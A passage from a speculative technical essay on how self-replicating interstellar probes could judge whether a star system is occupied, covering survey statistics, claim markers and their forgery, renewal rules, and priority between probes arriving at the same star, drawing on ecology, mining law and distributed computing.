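An occupancy check will therefore often end without a detection, and the probe has to judge how strongly this suggests the system is empty. Wildlife biologists have the same problem when they visit a pond and hear no frogs. In 2002, Darryl MacKenzie and colleagues published a way to estimate how many sites a species occupies when surveyors often miss it.

Biologists estimate occupancy by visiting each pond repeatedly. Let P be the probability that a pond is occupied by frogs and D the probability that one visit detects them if they are there. If surveyors hear frogs only on the second of three visits, the probability of that record is P x (1 - D) x D x (1 - D). If they hear nothing on all three visits, either the pond is empty or they missed the frogs each time, so the probability of that record is (1 - P) + P x (1 - D)^3. Biologists can then find the values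 of P and D that best fit the records from many ponds.

A probe that knows P and D can work out the probability that a system is occupied after n clear surveys:

P_n = P x (1 - D)^n / [P x (1 - D)^n + 1 - P]

If one system in ten is occupied and each survey has an even chance of detecting an occupant, five clear surveys lower the probability of occupancy from 0.1 to about 0.0035. But the formula assumes that every occupant is detectable. If a share h of occupants is undetectable, h + (1 - h) x (1 - D)^n has to replace (1 - D)^n in both places. The table shows the probabilities when h is one fifth.

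| Clear surveys | Probability of an occupant if all are detectable | Probability if one in five is never detectable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.0035 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.022 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.022 |

The last column stops falling because the surveys cannot detect some occupants. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are occupied, 80 by detectable occupants and 20 by undetectable ones. If each survey finds half of the remaining detectable occupants, only two or three of the 80 are still undiscovered after five surveys, along with all 20 undetectable ones. More surveys of the same kind can find only those last two or three. Similarly, in Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu's calculation, a search that is too coarse leaves the odds unchanged.

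A lineage could not discover this problem from its own records. A system with an undetectable occupant produces the same clear surveys as an empty one, so the lineage would estimate that 8 per cent of systems are occupied, when the true figure is 10 per cent. A probe using that estimate would calculate the risk that a system is occupied after five clear surveys as 0.0027, but the actual risk is nine times as high.

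A different kind of search can lower the floor. For example, an infrared survey that detected half of the occupants the cameras always miss would lower it from 0.022 to 0.011. Requiring every occupant to leave a marker would also lower the floor, as long as occupants complied.

The frog method only partly applies to probes. Biologists can compare many similar ponds, but the first probe in a region has only one system and records from home that may be thousands of years old. The method also assumes that a site's occupancy does not change between visits, so it would miss a rival that arrives after the last survey.

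### When to stop looking

People who try to eradicate invasive weeds or rats can never prove that none are left, so they also have to decide when to stop looking. A sensible approach is to keep surveying until the next survey would cost more than the damage it is expected to prevent, and then declare the species gone.

Suppose that using a vacant system has a value of 1 and building in an occupied one does harm L. If P_n is the probability that a system is occupied after n clear surveys, building makes sense only when P_n × L < 1 - P_n, which simplifies to P_n < 1 / (1 + L). If L is 20, the limit is about 0.048, and two clear surveys are enough to get below it.

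It may still be worth looking again. If all occupants are detectable, a third survey has a 1.35 per cent chance of finding one, which would prevent a loss of 20, so the survey is worth about 0.27. If the delay causes a loss of 0.05, the probe should do the survey. By the same calculation, the fifth survey is worth about 0.07 and the sixth 0.035, so the probe should stop after five and build. If a fifth of occupants are undetectable, it should still stop after five, but the risk in building is seven times as high.

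If a mistake is more serious, with L at 100, the probability that the system is occupied has to fall below 0.0099. Four surveys that find nothing are enough if all occupants are detectable. If a fifth are undetectable, the probability stays above 0.0099 however many surveys the probe makes, because it can't fall below 0.022. The probe should then leave without searching, unless it has another method to try.

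If each survey takes a hundred craft 330 years, five surveys add about 1,600 years to every cycle at the expansion front. With Barlow's 100-light-year hops, a cycle takes 11,000 years, so the front would slow by only about 13 per cent. With 5-light-year hops, a cycle takes 1,500 years, so the surveys would more than double its length.

A rule that works well for one probe may still work badly for the lineage. The remaining risk of 2.4 per cent assumes that only one system in ten is occupied, and that fraction rises as the lineage spreads. Once nine systems in ten are occupied, the probability that a system is occupied after five clear surveys is 0.22 if every occupant is detectable, and 0.67 if a fifth are not. A probe that still used the one-in-ten figure from launch would build far too often.

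The number of launches per site also matters. Suppose the probes' instruments have a blind spot that hides every occupant in one system out of five. After five surveys, a probe that reaches an occupied system still has a 22.5 per cent chance of judging it vacant. At five or more launches per site, this error rate lets surplus sites keep multiplying after all the systems are full. Without the blind spot, five surveys would prevent this at up to 31 launches per site.

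Dormant probes might be found in the way that weed programmes find dormant seeds. Seeds can lie in the soil for years, where a survey of the plants above ground will miss them, so programmes usually keep checking for sprouts for as long as the seeds can survive. Vidal and colleagues suggest that a probe might alternate between activity and hibernation to save energy and limit wear. Ellery thinks that long-lived probes would have to repair themselves, perhaps every few centuries. If so, and if the repairs give off enough heat to detect, watching a system for several centuries could reveal occupants that repeated quick surveys would miss, though not a probe that can stay dormant for a million years.

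### Whether a dead probe counts

The search may also turn up a probe that no longer works. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) notes that an alien spacecraft in the Solar System would be an unambiguous sign of technology whether it was operational or not. But whether a probe works matters a great deal for an occupancy rule, because a dead factory cannot copy itself and so gives little reason to leave the system idle.

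Wrecks could become very common. If factories last a million years on average, nearly all the early ones will have failed by the time Barlow's front has crossed the galaxy, 11 million years after launch. Their remains would last much longer. Ellery estimates that small impacts would take about 40 to 80 million years on average to destroy or bury machinery on the Moon, and up to 300 million for some materials. If wrecks count as occupants, no system can be reused until its wreck is gone, and the lineage may gradually die out behind its own front.

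A designer who worries most about altered descendants might prefer that probes treat a system as occupied even if it contains only the wreck of an earlier factory. Counting wrecks would limit how many times the lineage could ever replicate, at least until the remains disappeared. If wrecks do not count, the rule limits only how many systems are occupied at once. Probes can then go on replacing failed factories indefinitely, and each replacement is another chance for a copying error.

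If wrecks do not count as occupants, a probe must be able to tell a dead machine from a dormant one, and from a distance both are cold and silent. It could send a signal and wait for an answer, or send a craft to inspect the machine, but inspection might not be conclusive because a damaged factory might still be able to repair itself. Within one lineage, the makers could require every working probe to answer a signal within, say, 1,000 years, so that a newcomer could treat any machine that stayed silent for longer as dead. Probes from another lineage might not follow this rule, so a newcomer could not infer from their silence that they were dead.

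## Markers that claim a system: honesty, forgery and decay

A lineage could shorten the search by requiring every probe that settles to leave a claim marker, an object or signal showing that someone holds the system. A newcomer could then read the marker instead of searching the asteroid belt for a machine that might be dormant or dead. But rivals have a reason to fake markers, because a plaque is far easier to build than a factory.

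### What a marker has to convey

People who search for extraterrestrial intelligence already have terms for simpler markers. *Taxonomy and Jargon in SETI as an Interdisciplinary Field of Study* (2018) defines a beacon as a signal or artefact that its makers meant strangers to discover, so it should be obvious and obviously artificial. *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (2018) uses "dial tone" or "door bell" for a beacon that communicates only that technological life exists. Under an occupancy rule, a newcomer also has to learn who holds the system, which region the claim covers, when the claim began and whether the holder still works.

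Prospectors on public land in the United States have to supply much the same information. Under the General Mining Law of 1872, the record of a claim must give the claimant's name, the date and a description that locates the claim by reference to a natural object or permanent monument. To keep the claim, the holder also had to do at least $100 worth of work on it each year, which showed that someone was still using it.

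A probe could engrave a plaque with its lineage, the date and the region it claims. It would have to name the stars and belts in that region, since two probes may draw a system's edge in different places. But the claim's holder could stop working at any time after the engraving, so a plaque alone can't show whether the holder still works.

### Why a newcomer might believe it

Biologists face a similar puzzle in explaining why weak stags don't all roar loudly if a loud roar scares off rivals. *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) models signallers that each have a hidden quality q and choose a level of advertising a. Receivers see a and infer a quality p. The signaller's fitness, w(a, p, q), decreases with a and increases with p. Grafen shows that honest signalling can last if the fitness lost through extra advertising, relative to the fitness gained from a higher p, is smaller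 for signallers with a higher q.

He also proves the reverse, that lasting signals of this kind must meet these conditions. Receivers would ignore an uninformative signal, so the level of advertising must reveal quality. Any signaller could look better by advertising a little more, so the extra advertising must do it more harm than good. Higher-quality signallers still advertise more, so the same increase must harm them less.

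Suppose being left alone is worth 10 units of resources to a probe, and making a thousand-tonne engraved monument uses 2 units for a working factory and 15 for a lone probe with no factory. The factory would gain a net 8 units by making the monument and the lone probe would lose 5, so a monument is good evidence that someone built a factory. A plaque that uses 0.1 units for either of them is no evidence of a factory. Even a monument shows only that the factory worked at the time.

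A signal can also be honest even if it takes no resources to make. In Magnus Enquist's 1985 model, as Grafen describes it, two animals each choose freely between signals A and B before a contest. Strong animals choose A and weak ones choose B. A weak animal could choose A just as easily, but it would then have to fight any strong opponent that also chose A. Some paper wasps have a signal of this kind that takes few resources to make, a pattern of black marks on the face that correlates with size and rank. In 2004, Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale used paint to alter the pattern on subordinate wasps. Dominant wasps attacked these wasps more than those whose paint left the pattern unchanged.

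The same approach could work for markers if newcomers inspect some of them. If a maker gains G from an undetected fake and loses F from a detected one, faking brings an expected loss once newcomers inspect more than G / (G + F) of all markers. When F is 20 times G, inspecting one marker in 20 is enough. But a wasp caught bluffing is hurt immediately, while a lineage caught with a false plaque loses only the plaque. If that loss is a hundredth of G, newcomers would have to inspect about 99 per cent of markers. For a lower inspection rate to deter fakes, the lineage would have to lose more than the plaque, for example because other probes then disregard all its markers. News of the fake would take years to reach even the nearest of those probes.

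Fakes would not necessarily destroy trust in markers either. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* argues that stable signals need to be honest only on average. Grafen's example is harmless prey with the bright colours of nasty species, which predators avoid as long as bright prey are nastier on average. Markers could work even if most were fake. Suppose a newcomer builds only when the chance of an occupant is below 4.8 per cent, as in the earlier example, and cannot investigate further. It should stay away even if 19 markers in 20 are fakes, because the chance of an occupant is still 5 per cent. This makes faking very attractive.

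A newcomer would do better to look for by-products of the holder's normal activity. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) defines a cue as a trait that reveals quality but arose for some other reason. A factory's waste heat is a cue in this sense. To imitate the 7 megawatts that one factory module gives off, a rival would need a power source of about the same size.

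### What animals do with scent marks

Many mammals mark their territories with dung, urine or scent from glands. In *A Reassessment of the Function of Scent Marking in Territories*, Gosling (1982) proposed that an intruder uses these marks to identify the owner, by remembering their scent and comparing it with that of any animal it meets. If the scents match, the animal is probably the owner. An animal that has held ground long enough to mark it thoroughly is likely to be strong, and it has more to lose than the intruder has to gain, so most intruders do best to leave without a fight. Gosling rejected zoologists' earlier view that the marks kept rivals out, because observers of many species had watched intruders walk through marked ground undeterred.

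This would explain why territorial male hartebeest, large African antelopes, rub their foreheads in their own dung and then stand still while an intruder sniffs their necks. Gosling also cites an experiment in which male rabbits gave way to a rival when the smell of the rival's own chin and anal glands, which rabbits use to mark territory, was present. The smell of a gland they do not use for marking had no effect.

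The evidence for matching is only suggestive. Scientific American's *Respect the Boundaries of The Beaver* points out that much of the behaviour Gosling predicted would also make sense if the marks worked as a fence. *Territorial Polemics* reports that stray tamarins (small South American monkeys) run from resident groups without getting close enough to smell them.

Researchers have also forged scent marks. *How to Trick a Wolf* (Ausband and Mitchell) describes laying 64.7 kilometres of them in Idaho to steer packs away from certain areas. *No trespassing* (Ausband, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) reports that the false boundary worked in its first year but that wolves crossed it in the second. The researchers suspect that the boundary needs a continuous presence, and a University of Montana summary of the work recommends refreshing the marks more often. The wolves may have learned that no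 pack was defending the marked area, but the study had no control group, so something else may have changed between the two summers.

African wild dogs have been easier to fool. *Managing the ranging behaviour of African wild dogs* (Jackson, McNutt and Apps, 2012) reports that resident dogs turned back after researchers placed marks from other dogs along the edge of a reserve in Botswana. Scientific American's *Don't Fence Me In* reports that when a pack made its den near the boundary, Jackson added five more marks, and the pack moved 30 kilometres within three days. Botswana Predator Conservation's *Communicating with African Wild Dogs Using BioBoundary Chemical Signals* reports that the dogs respond to single components made in a laboratory as they do to natural marks, so a forger needs to copy only the parts of a mark that the receiver checks.

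Genuine marks can also mislead, because they may outlast their owners. *BioBoundary Confines Wild Dogs* (krugerpark.co.za) reports that four of ten study packs died after a rabies outbreak in 1996, and that neighbouring packs took several months to move into the empty territories.

### Bluffs, copies, erasures and false dates

A digital signature would be much harder to forge than a smell. The signer keeps a secret number called the private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer can use the private key to compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature. A valid signature shows that the signer had the private key and that nobody has altered the message since. The launch programme could sign the public keys of its first probes, which would sign their daughters' keys, and so on. A newcomer from the same lineage would need to carry only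 the programme's public key to check this chain of signatures. A probe from another lineage could not identify the key's owner.

Signatures do not stop a lineage from claiming systems it has never settled. It could send out small craft that carry only signed plaques, and claim a hundred systems with fewer resources than it would need to settle one. A newcomer could respond with a version of Gosling's matching, by broadcasting a random number and asking the holder to sign it with the key that signed the plaque. A recording of an earlier answer would not work, because the number is new. If the right answer comes back within ten hours, a device with the key must be within five light hours, or about 36 au. This proves that the key is present, but not that the system is settled, because a small transmitter could hold the key.

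If a rival copies a genuine marker and leaves it at another star, the signature will still be valid. The lineage can prevent this by including the star's name in the signed text. But after a factory fails, a rival could still keep planting copies of the factory's marker in the same system to keep everyone else away. Newcomers could detect this only if claims expire or if the holder has to answer.

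A rival could also move a marker. This matters if the claim covers everything within a certain distance of the marker, but not if the signed text names the star and the belts.

A signature cannot protect a marker from being destroyed. Hartebeest take over territories partly by destroying the owner's markers. Gosling describes strong males that walk from one dung pile to the next in a neighbour's territory, pawing each pile and adding their own dung, sometimes for weeks, while the owner follows and does the same. A probe could guard against erasure by sending copies of its claim to neighbouring systems. A newcomer would then have to query those systems too, but a reply from 5 light years away takes only ten years, compared with 500 years for the flight.

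False dates are harder to rule out, because whoever has the private key can sign any date, but neighbours can help here too. Suppose a neighbour sends out a random number in year 1,000 and receives a signed claim containing that number by year 1,010. The holder must have signed the claim between those years, so the date is known to within ten years. The exchange also shows that a device with the key was within 5 light years of the neighbour. Neighbours on several sides could narrow its position down to the system, unless a forger had placed a copy of the key near each of them.

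Physical clocks are easier to forge. The Voyager spacecraft carry a patch of uranium-238 on the covers of their records, so that a finder could measure how much has decayed and work out how long ago they left Earth. A forger could make a new patch look old by mixing in the decay products beforehand.

Even a correct date on a marker cannot prove that the holder arrived first. An earlier occupant may have left no marker, or someone may have destroyed the one it left. Signatures can show that a claim existed by a certain year, but they cannot rule out an older one.

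The keys also have to stay secret for a very long time. If breaking a signature takes 2^128 guesses, a rival would have to make about 10^25 guesses per second to finish within a million years. A rival is more likely to find a better method of attack. Large quantum computers would break most of the signatures in common use today. Newer types should resist them, but people have studied public-key signatures only since the 1970s.

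Theft may be a greater danger than codebreaking. Each probe has to carry its private key, so a rival might capture both. In Barlow's scheme, a probe on the far side of the galaxy would rely on a chain of about 1,000 keys. If each key had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stolen, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that a thief had at least one. The thief could then issue valid keys to false descendants. A warning about the theft could take up to 100,000 years to reach every probe.

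### How long a marker lasts

Planners for a nuclear waste site in New Mexico worked out in detail how to make a marker that lasts. Government rules required them to warn people about the buried waste as permanently as practicable, and set 10,000 years as the period of concern. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) describes how two teams of experts designed markers and estimated how likely the designs were to work. Both teams proposed large banks of earth, inscribed stone monoliths, buried plaques, messages in several languages, and a star map from which a reader could calculate the site's age.

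One team agreed on estimates, which varied with the technology of the society that found the markers. The table shows the estimates for people drilling for water after 10,000 years. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Technology of the finders | Markers survive | Finders read surviving markers correctly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced than today's | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
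| Similar to today's | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Less advanced than today's | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

These figures are opinions about human societies and desert weather, so they do not apply to a plaque on an asteroid. But they show that a marker can survive and still fail because nobody understands it. Probes from the same lineage could share a format, although altered descendants might lose it. Another lineage would have to decipher the marker from scratch.

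The teams also recommended materials that nobody would want to recycle, since a probe could use a slab of refined metal as ore. Grafen's argument requires a marker that takes a lot of resources to make, but a marker is more likely to last if its material isn't worth salvaging. Deep engraving in ordinary rock might meet both requirements.

Stone lasts much longer where there is no air or water. Small impacts wear away rock on the Moon at roughly a millimetre per million years, so letters a centimetre deep could last for about ten million years if no larger impact destroyed or buried them. A marker drifting freely in the asteroid belt would absorb sunlight and give off the heat unevenly, which would slowly push it out of its original orbit. The distance between a 10-metre object and the star could change by a few million kilometres in a million years, so a large moon or asteroid would be a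 safer place for a marker.

Electronics are much more fragile. A spacecraft between the planets receives about 0.17 gray of radiation from cosmic rays each year, and the toughest space computer chips can withstand around 10,000 gray. At that rate, the chips would fail after about 60,000 years, though a few metres of rock would protect them for longer. Radiation can also corrupt stored data, and since changing a single bit makes a signature invalid, a damaged genuine marker could look like a forgery. The holder would have to store several copies, or enough extra data to repair the errors.

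A factory could keep a radio beacon going by replacing it. If each beacon lasts 1,000 years and each replacement succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that a beacon is still running after a million years is 37 per cent. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, each replacement would have to succeed 99.999 per cent of the time.

Animal scent marks have a short range, which Roberts and Gosling (2001), in *The Economic Consequences of Advertising Scent Marks*, attribute partly to the need for the marks to last between the owner's visits. An engraved plaque has the same weakness, because a newcomer might have to come close to read it. The best arrangement is probably a plaque giving the name, region and date, and a beacon to direct newcomers to it and show that something still works.

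### Claims that lapse

If a beacon goes silent, a newcomer has to decide how long to respect the claim. Claims could lapse unless the holder renews them, which is somewhat how scent marks work. *Female Chemical Signalling Underlying Reproduction in Mammals* suggests that territorial marking may be honest because only an owner that successfully holds its territory will have the most abundant or freshest marks there.

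United States mining law has tried both a lenient and a strict rule for claims that holders fail to maintain. Under the 1872 law, a holder who skipped a year's work lost the exclusive right to the ground, but could regain it by resuming work before anyone else made a claim. A 1976 law added an annual filing and treated a missed deadline as proof that the holder had abandoned the claim. The Locke family filed on 31 December 1980, one day late because the law required filing before 31 December, and the government declared their working gravel claims void. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1985.

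With a long renewal interval, a dead factory's claim keeps a vacant system idle (a false occupancy). Shortening the interval gives a working factory more chances to miss a renewal, after which a newcomer may build in the occupied system (a false vacancy).

Suppose that a factory works for M years, renews its claim every T years, and misses a fraction e of its renewals because of breakdowns or lost signals. When it finally fails, its claim lasts for another T/2 years on average. While it works, it wrongly loses its claim about e x M / T times, if it regains the claim each time. If one wrongful lapse does as much harm as K idle years, the total cost is

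C = T/2 + K x e x M / T

which is lowest when T is the square root of 2 x K x e x M. The table assumes that M is a million years, e is 1 in 1,000 and K is 50,000.

| Years between renewals | Idle years after the factory fails | Wrongful lapses while it works | Total cost in idle years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 500,050 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 50,500 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 0.01 | 50,500 |

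Without a grace period, the best renewal interval is 10,000 years, but adding one works better. If the factory renews every 1,000 years and loses its claim only after missing two renewals in a row, the expected number of wrongful lapses falls to about 0.001. The claim then outlasts a dead factory by 1,500 years on average, and the total loss is about 1,550 idle years. These figures assume that one missed renewal does not make another more likely. A breakdown that took 3,000 years to repair would cause several misses in a row, so the grace period has to be longer than the longest repair the designers expect.

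Letting a late holder resume, as the 1872 law did, would reduce the harm further, because the holder would lose its claim only if a newcomer arrived during the gap. If newcomers arrive once every 11,000 years on average, the chance that one arrives during a 1,000-year gap is about 9 per cent.

The renewal must also depend on the factory. An automatic transmitter with its own power supply could keep renewing the claim long after the factory had failed. American mining law has allowed something similar since the early 1990s, when Congress replaced the annual work requirement with a fee for most claims. Paying the fee shows that someone still wants the claim, but not that anyone is mining it. A lineage could instead require each renewal to include a plate of freshly refined metal, which a working factory could easily make but a transmitter could not.

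## Two probes bound for the same star

Surveys and markers can reveal a rival that has already settled, but they don't help when two probes are travelling to the same vacant star, because neither has built anything there for the other to find. Each probe could check the star before launch, correctly judge it vacant, and still arrive to find the other there.

### How old the information is on arrival

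At launch, a probe sees a star d light years away as it was d/c years earlier, because the light took that long to arrive. The flight then takes d/v years. By the time the probe gets there, the age of its launch information in years is

d/c + d/v

Light from a star 10 light years away takes 10 years to reach the launch site, and a probe flying at a tenth of the speed of light takes another 100 years to reach the star, so the launch site's information is 110 years old when the probe arrives. For one of Barlow's 100-light-year hops at 1 per cent of the speed of light, the delay is 100 + 10,000 = 10,100 years. If other probes reach a given star once every 11,000 years on average, the chance that at least one arrives during the delay is about 1 per cent for the short flight and 60 per cent for the long one. Better telescopes at the launch site would hardly change this, because nearly all of the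 delay is flight time.

The probe can keep watching the star as it flies. What it sees from x light years away will be x/c + x/v years old when it arrives, so its information gets fresher as it approaches. It might well see a rival arrive. Barlow points out that slowing down from 1 per cent of the speed of light takes so much energy, over so long a period, that anyone already in the system would notice. A ten-million-tonne craft at that speed has about 4.5 x 10^22 joules of kinetic energy. If it loses that over ten years, the average power is 1.4 x 10^14 watts, about 20 million times the heat from one of Ellery's factory modules.

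A probe that receives this news needs fuel to change course. Suppose the nearest alternative star is 5 light years to one side of the original target. The table shows the angle through which a probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would have to turn, and the required change in velocity as a percentage of its cruising speed. For comparison, stopping requires 100 per cent.

| Light years left | Age of the information on arrival | Turn | Change in velocity |
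|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,050 years | 6° | 10% |
| 5 | 505 years | 45° | 77% |
| 1 | 101 years | 79° | 127% |

A probe with a 10 per cent reserve could divert to another star only while its information was still thousands of years out of date. A probe with just enough fuel to stop could divert only if it flew past the new star too.

The target's own gravity would hardly help. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, give the largest change in velocity that a craft can get by swinging past a star:

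Δv = u_esc^2 / (u_esc^2 / 2u + u)

Here u is the craft's speed relative to the star and u_esc is the escape speed at the star's surface, about 618 kilometres per second for the Sun. At a Voyager-like 9 kilometres per second, a craft could almost reverse direction. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, it could turn by only 2.4 degrees even if it skimmed the surface, and at 10 per cent by about 0.02 degrees.

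### Sending one probe to each star

A lineage could prevent most of these meetings by assigning every star in advance. Bjørk (2007), in *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes*, simulates non-replicating probes that avoid each other without exchanging messages. Each large probe carries four or eight small ones, which explore the nearest 40,000 stars. Each small probe stays in its own layer of the galactic disc, for example 0 to 50 parsecs above the middle. It works out its height from the apparent positions of known stars. Each large probe stays inside its own wedge of the disc, as seen from home.

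The weakness of this method is that stars move. In the roughly 100,000 years the small probes need, a star rising at 10 kilometres per second climbs about one parsec, so about 2 per cent of such stars would leave a 50-parsec layer during the search and might be visited twice or not at all. Bjørk also ignores the galaxy's rotation. Cotta and Morales (2009), in *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes*, give each small probe its own set of stars, but they accept that rotation could still bring probes sent in slightly different directions to the same star at different times.

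A list of named stars would avoid this, because a star stays on its list wherever it moves. The planner then has to predict where each star will be when the probe arrives. Zavoli, Federici and colleagues (2019), in *GTOC X*, did this for a competition to plan the settlement of a model galaxy with 100,000 moving stars. They chose starting points far enough apart that the branches would not compete for the same stars, marked out nine non-overlapping zones, and planned a separate tree of settlements in each. Their submitted plan covered 1,013 stars. An ordinary laptop found trees of up to 100 stars in minutes, so computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle.

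But the plan assumes that every ship arrives. In a self-replicating lineage, each probe would divide its list of stars among its daughters, so if a probe were lost, none of the stars on its list would be visited. If nine in ten probes arrive, roughly the minimum Barlow accepts, a star ten generations down the tree has only a 35 per cent chance of a visit.

The lineage would therefore have to reassign the lost stars, which brings back duplicates. A site that sends a probe 100 light years should hear from it after 10,100 years. If it hears nothing, it can send a replacement, but that probe would take another 10,000 years to arrive, and the original may already be there with a failed transmitter. Sending two probes at the start avoids that delay, and Barlow allows for "some useful duplication". With 15,000 stars and a 10 per cent loss rate, one probe per star would miss about 1,500 stars. Two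 per star would miss only about 150, but both probes would arrive at about 12,150 stars.

Beyond the first ring of sites, Barlow leaves neighbouring sites to decide which of them explores each star. He divides the stars into end nodes, where a probe builds a factory and explores but launches nothing, and branch nodes, where it also launches new probes. The sites, 10 to 100 light years apart, survey the surrounding stars by telescope and coordinate by exchanging messages. A message and its reply take 20 to 200 years, so even the most distant neighbours could complete five exchanges in the 1,000 years before launch. They could also spot regions where several probes had failed and send more.

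End nodes have another advantage if the label belongs to the star rather than the probe. A second probe that settles at one by mistake will still launch nothing, so the duplication cannot spread to other stars.

### Nicholson and Forgan's simulations

Nicholson and Forgan tested a simpler arrangement, in which each probe releases one copy when it reaches a star. The parent and copy then choose different destinations, and neither may choose a star that any probe has visited or is travelling to.

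The simulated stars are stationary in a box, at a density of one per cubic parsec. Bjørk gives a density of about 0.06 per cubic parsec for suitable stars near the Sun, which would put them two and a half times as far apart. Probes under their own power fly at 9 kilometres per second. They gather material for their copies on the way, so building takes no extra time, and every copy is perfect. Each probe also has instant access to where all the others have been and are going.

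The team ran each of three flight methods ten times at each of four box sizes. The table gives approximate results for the largest box, which held 200,000 stars.

| Flight method | Years for one probe that never copies itself | Years for self-replicating probes | Effect of the last 1% of stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines, to the nearest unvisited star | 10^10 | 5 x 10^6 to 10^7 | Adds about 40% to the time |
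| Slingshots, to the nearest unvisited star | 10^8 | 10^6 | Nearly triples the time |
| Slingshots, to the star that gives the most speed | 10^10 | 5 x 10^6 to 10^7 | Takes half the total time |

The last stars take so long to reach because the first probe to claim a star keeps it, even when another could get there sooner. Suppose probe A reaches its target in year 100 and claims the last unvisited star, which is 50 years' flight away. Probe B reaches its target in year 110 and is only five years from that star, but can't go there because A has claimed it. A arrives in year 150, although B could have arrived in year 115. Nicholson and Forgan suggest giving priority to the closest probe, or making a probe stop when its next flight would exceed a set length.

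They also call the instant knowledge unrealistic. It distorts the results more when the probes are faster. The largest box is about 190 light years along each side, so a message takes at most 330 years to cross it from corner to corner. At 9 kilometres per second, a flight of one parsec takes about 110,000 years, and a delay of 330 years would seldom matter. But slingshots eventually bring some probes to around 1 per cent of the speed of light. The same flight then takes about 330 years, and probes would often choose a star before hearing that another probe had claimed it.

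To make the messages realistic, Nicholson and Forgan propose leaving a beacon at each visited star, or a data box that later visitors read and update. Either would reduce duplication but not eliminate it. Suppose two sites want the same star, and each claims it at a random moment in the same 1,000 years. The chance that both claim it before hearing from the other is 2 per cent if the sites are 10 light years apart, and 19 per cent if they are 100 light years apart. Barlow's probes would have flown no more than a light year when the sites discovered the clash, so one of them could still turn aside with little waste, if both sites agree which one.

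### Who arrived first

Giving the system to the probe that arrived first can fail when two probes arrive at nearly the same time. Suppose they stop on opposite sides of a star, each as far out as Neptune is from the Sun. Light takes about eight hours to travel between them. If they arrive within eight hours of each other, each can claim the system before seeing the other, and both occupy it. If a probe must instead give way whenever it detects another before its own claim is settled, both give way and the system stays idle. With a boundary 1.6 light years from the star, either failure can happen when the probes arrive up to 3.2 years apart.

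The probes could wait, exchange their recorded arrival times and compare the same two numbers. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) describes a similar method for computers that share one resource. Each request has a timestamp, and a fixed ranking of the machines breaks ties. A machine goes ahead only when its request is the earliest and it has received a message with a later timestamp from every other machine. This prevents two machines from using the resource at once, but a single failed machine stops all the others. A probe would wait forever for a reply from one that had failed. A time limit would let it go ahead, but if the other probe had only been slow to repair its radio, both might go ahead.

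Timestamps also need an agreed frame of reference. In a note on the 1978 paper, Lamport credits his grasp of the problem to special relativity, under which observers can disagree about the order of two events, but only if light could not have travelled from one to the other in the time between them. If two arrivals are eight light hours apart in distance and less than five minutes apart in time, their order can differ between the star's frame and that of a probe still moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light. For arrivals 3.2 light years apart, the time limit is about 12 days. Designers can remove the ambiguity by specifying the star's frame for timestamps.

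The probes also need to correct their clocks. During a 10,000-year flight at 1 per cent of the speed of light, a perfect clock falls half a year behind one at home. A probe can calculate that error, but not random drift. At one part in a million, the figure Lamport gives for crystal clocks, drift could make a clock nearly four days fast or slow, so two such probes should treat arrivals less than about a week apart as a tie.

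Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no device can guarantee a yes-or-no decision within a fixed time if its input varies continuously, as the gap between two signals does. The name comes from a donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay. Random noise does not solve the problem, because it is as likely to push the device into balance as out of it. According to Branicky (1993), in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, even the best device needs time that grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the gap between the signals. The delay matters for a computer that has to decide before its next instruction, but hardly at all for a probe. If the chance of still being undecided halves every nanosecond, it falls below 1 in 10^300 within a microsecond.

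Choosing the event that counts is harder. Suppose probe A arrives in year 0 and begins 1,600 years of surveys. Probe B arrives in year 200, leaves a marker at once and has a factory running by year 1,200. A wins if arrival counts, and B wins if the first marker or the first factory counts.

Giving the system to the first probe to arrive favours the careful probe, but it would also give the system to one that broke down on arrival, and the burst of energy from braking may be the only independent evidence of the arrival date. Going by the first marker encourages probes to claim the system before they check it. Going by the first factory shows which probe can use the system, but lets both build for centuries before one has to stop. A provisional marker placed on arrival, which lapses unless a factory follows by a set date, would probably work best. It would protect A during its surveys without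 permanently reserving the system for a broken probe.

### Identity numbers and random waits

Probes can also settle a claim by comparing identity numbers, which requires no clocks. If the lower number wins, two probes that can receive each other's signals need only one exchange. The rule should apply only before either probe has an established claim. Otherwise, a newcomer with a low number could displace a factory that had been running for 5,000 years.

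The numbers must also be unique. If 4 x 10^11 probes each picked a random 128-bit number, the chance that any two matched would be about 2 in 10^16. But copies that start their random number generators from the same stored value would all pick the same number. Two probes with equal numbers would both stay or both give way, depending on how their shared software handles a tie. A physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay, would prevent this.

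Random waiting needs no numbers. Each probe picks a random time between zero and W years, and the one with the shorter wait claims the system and announces it. This fails if the two waits differ by less than the time τ that the announcement takes to arrive, which happens with probability

1 - (1 - τ/W)^2

If τ is 3.2 years and W is 1,000, the chance of a clash is 0.6 per cent. With n probes, the exponent becomes n. If sixty probes were waiting at one star, as Barlow's largest launches might allow, the chance would rise to 17 per cent.

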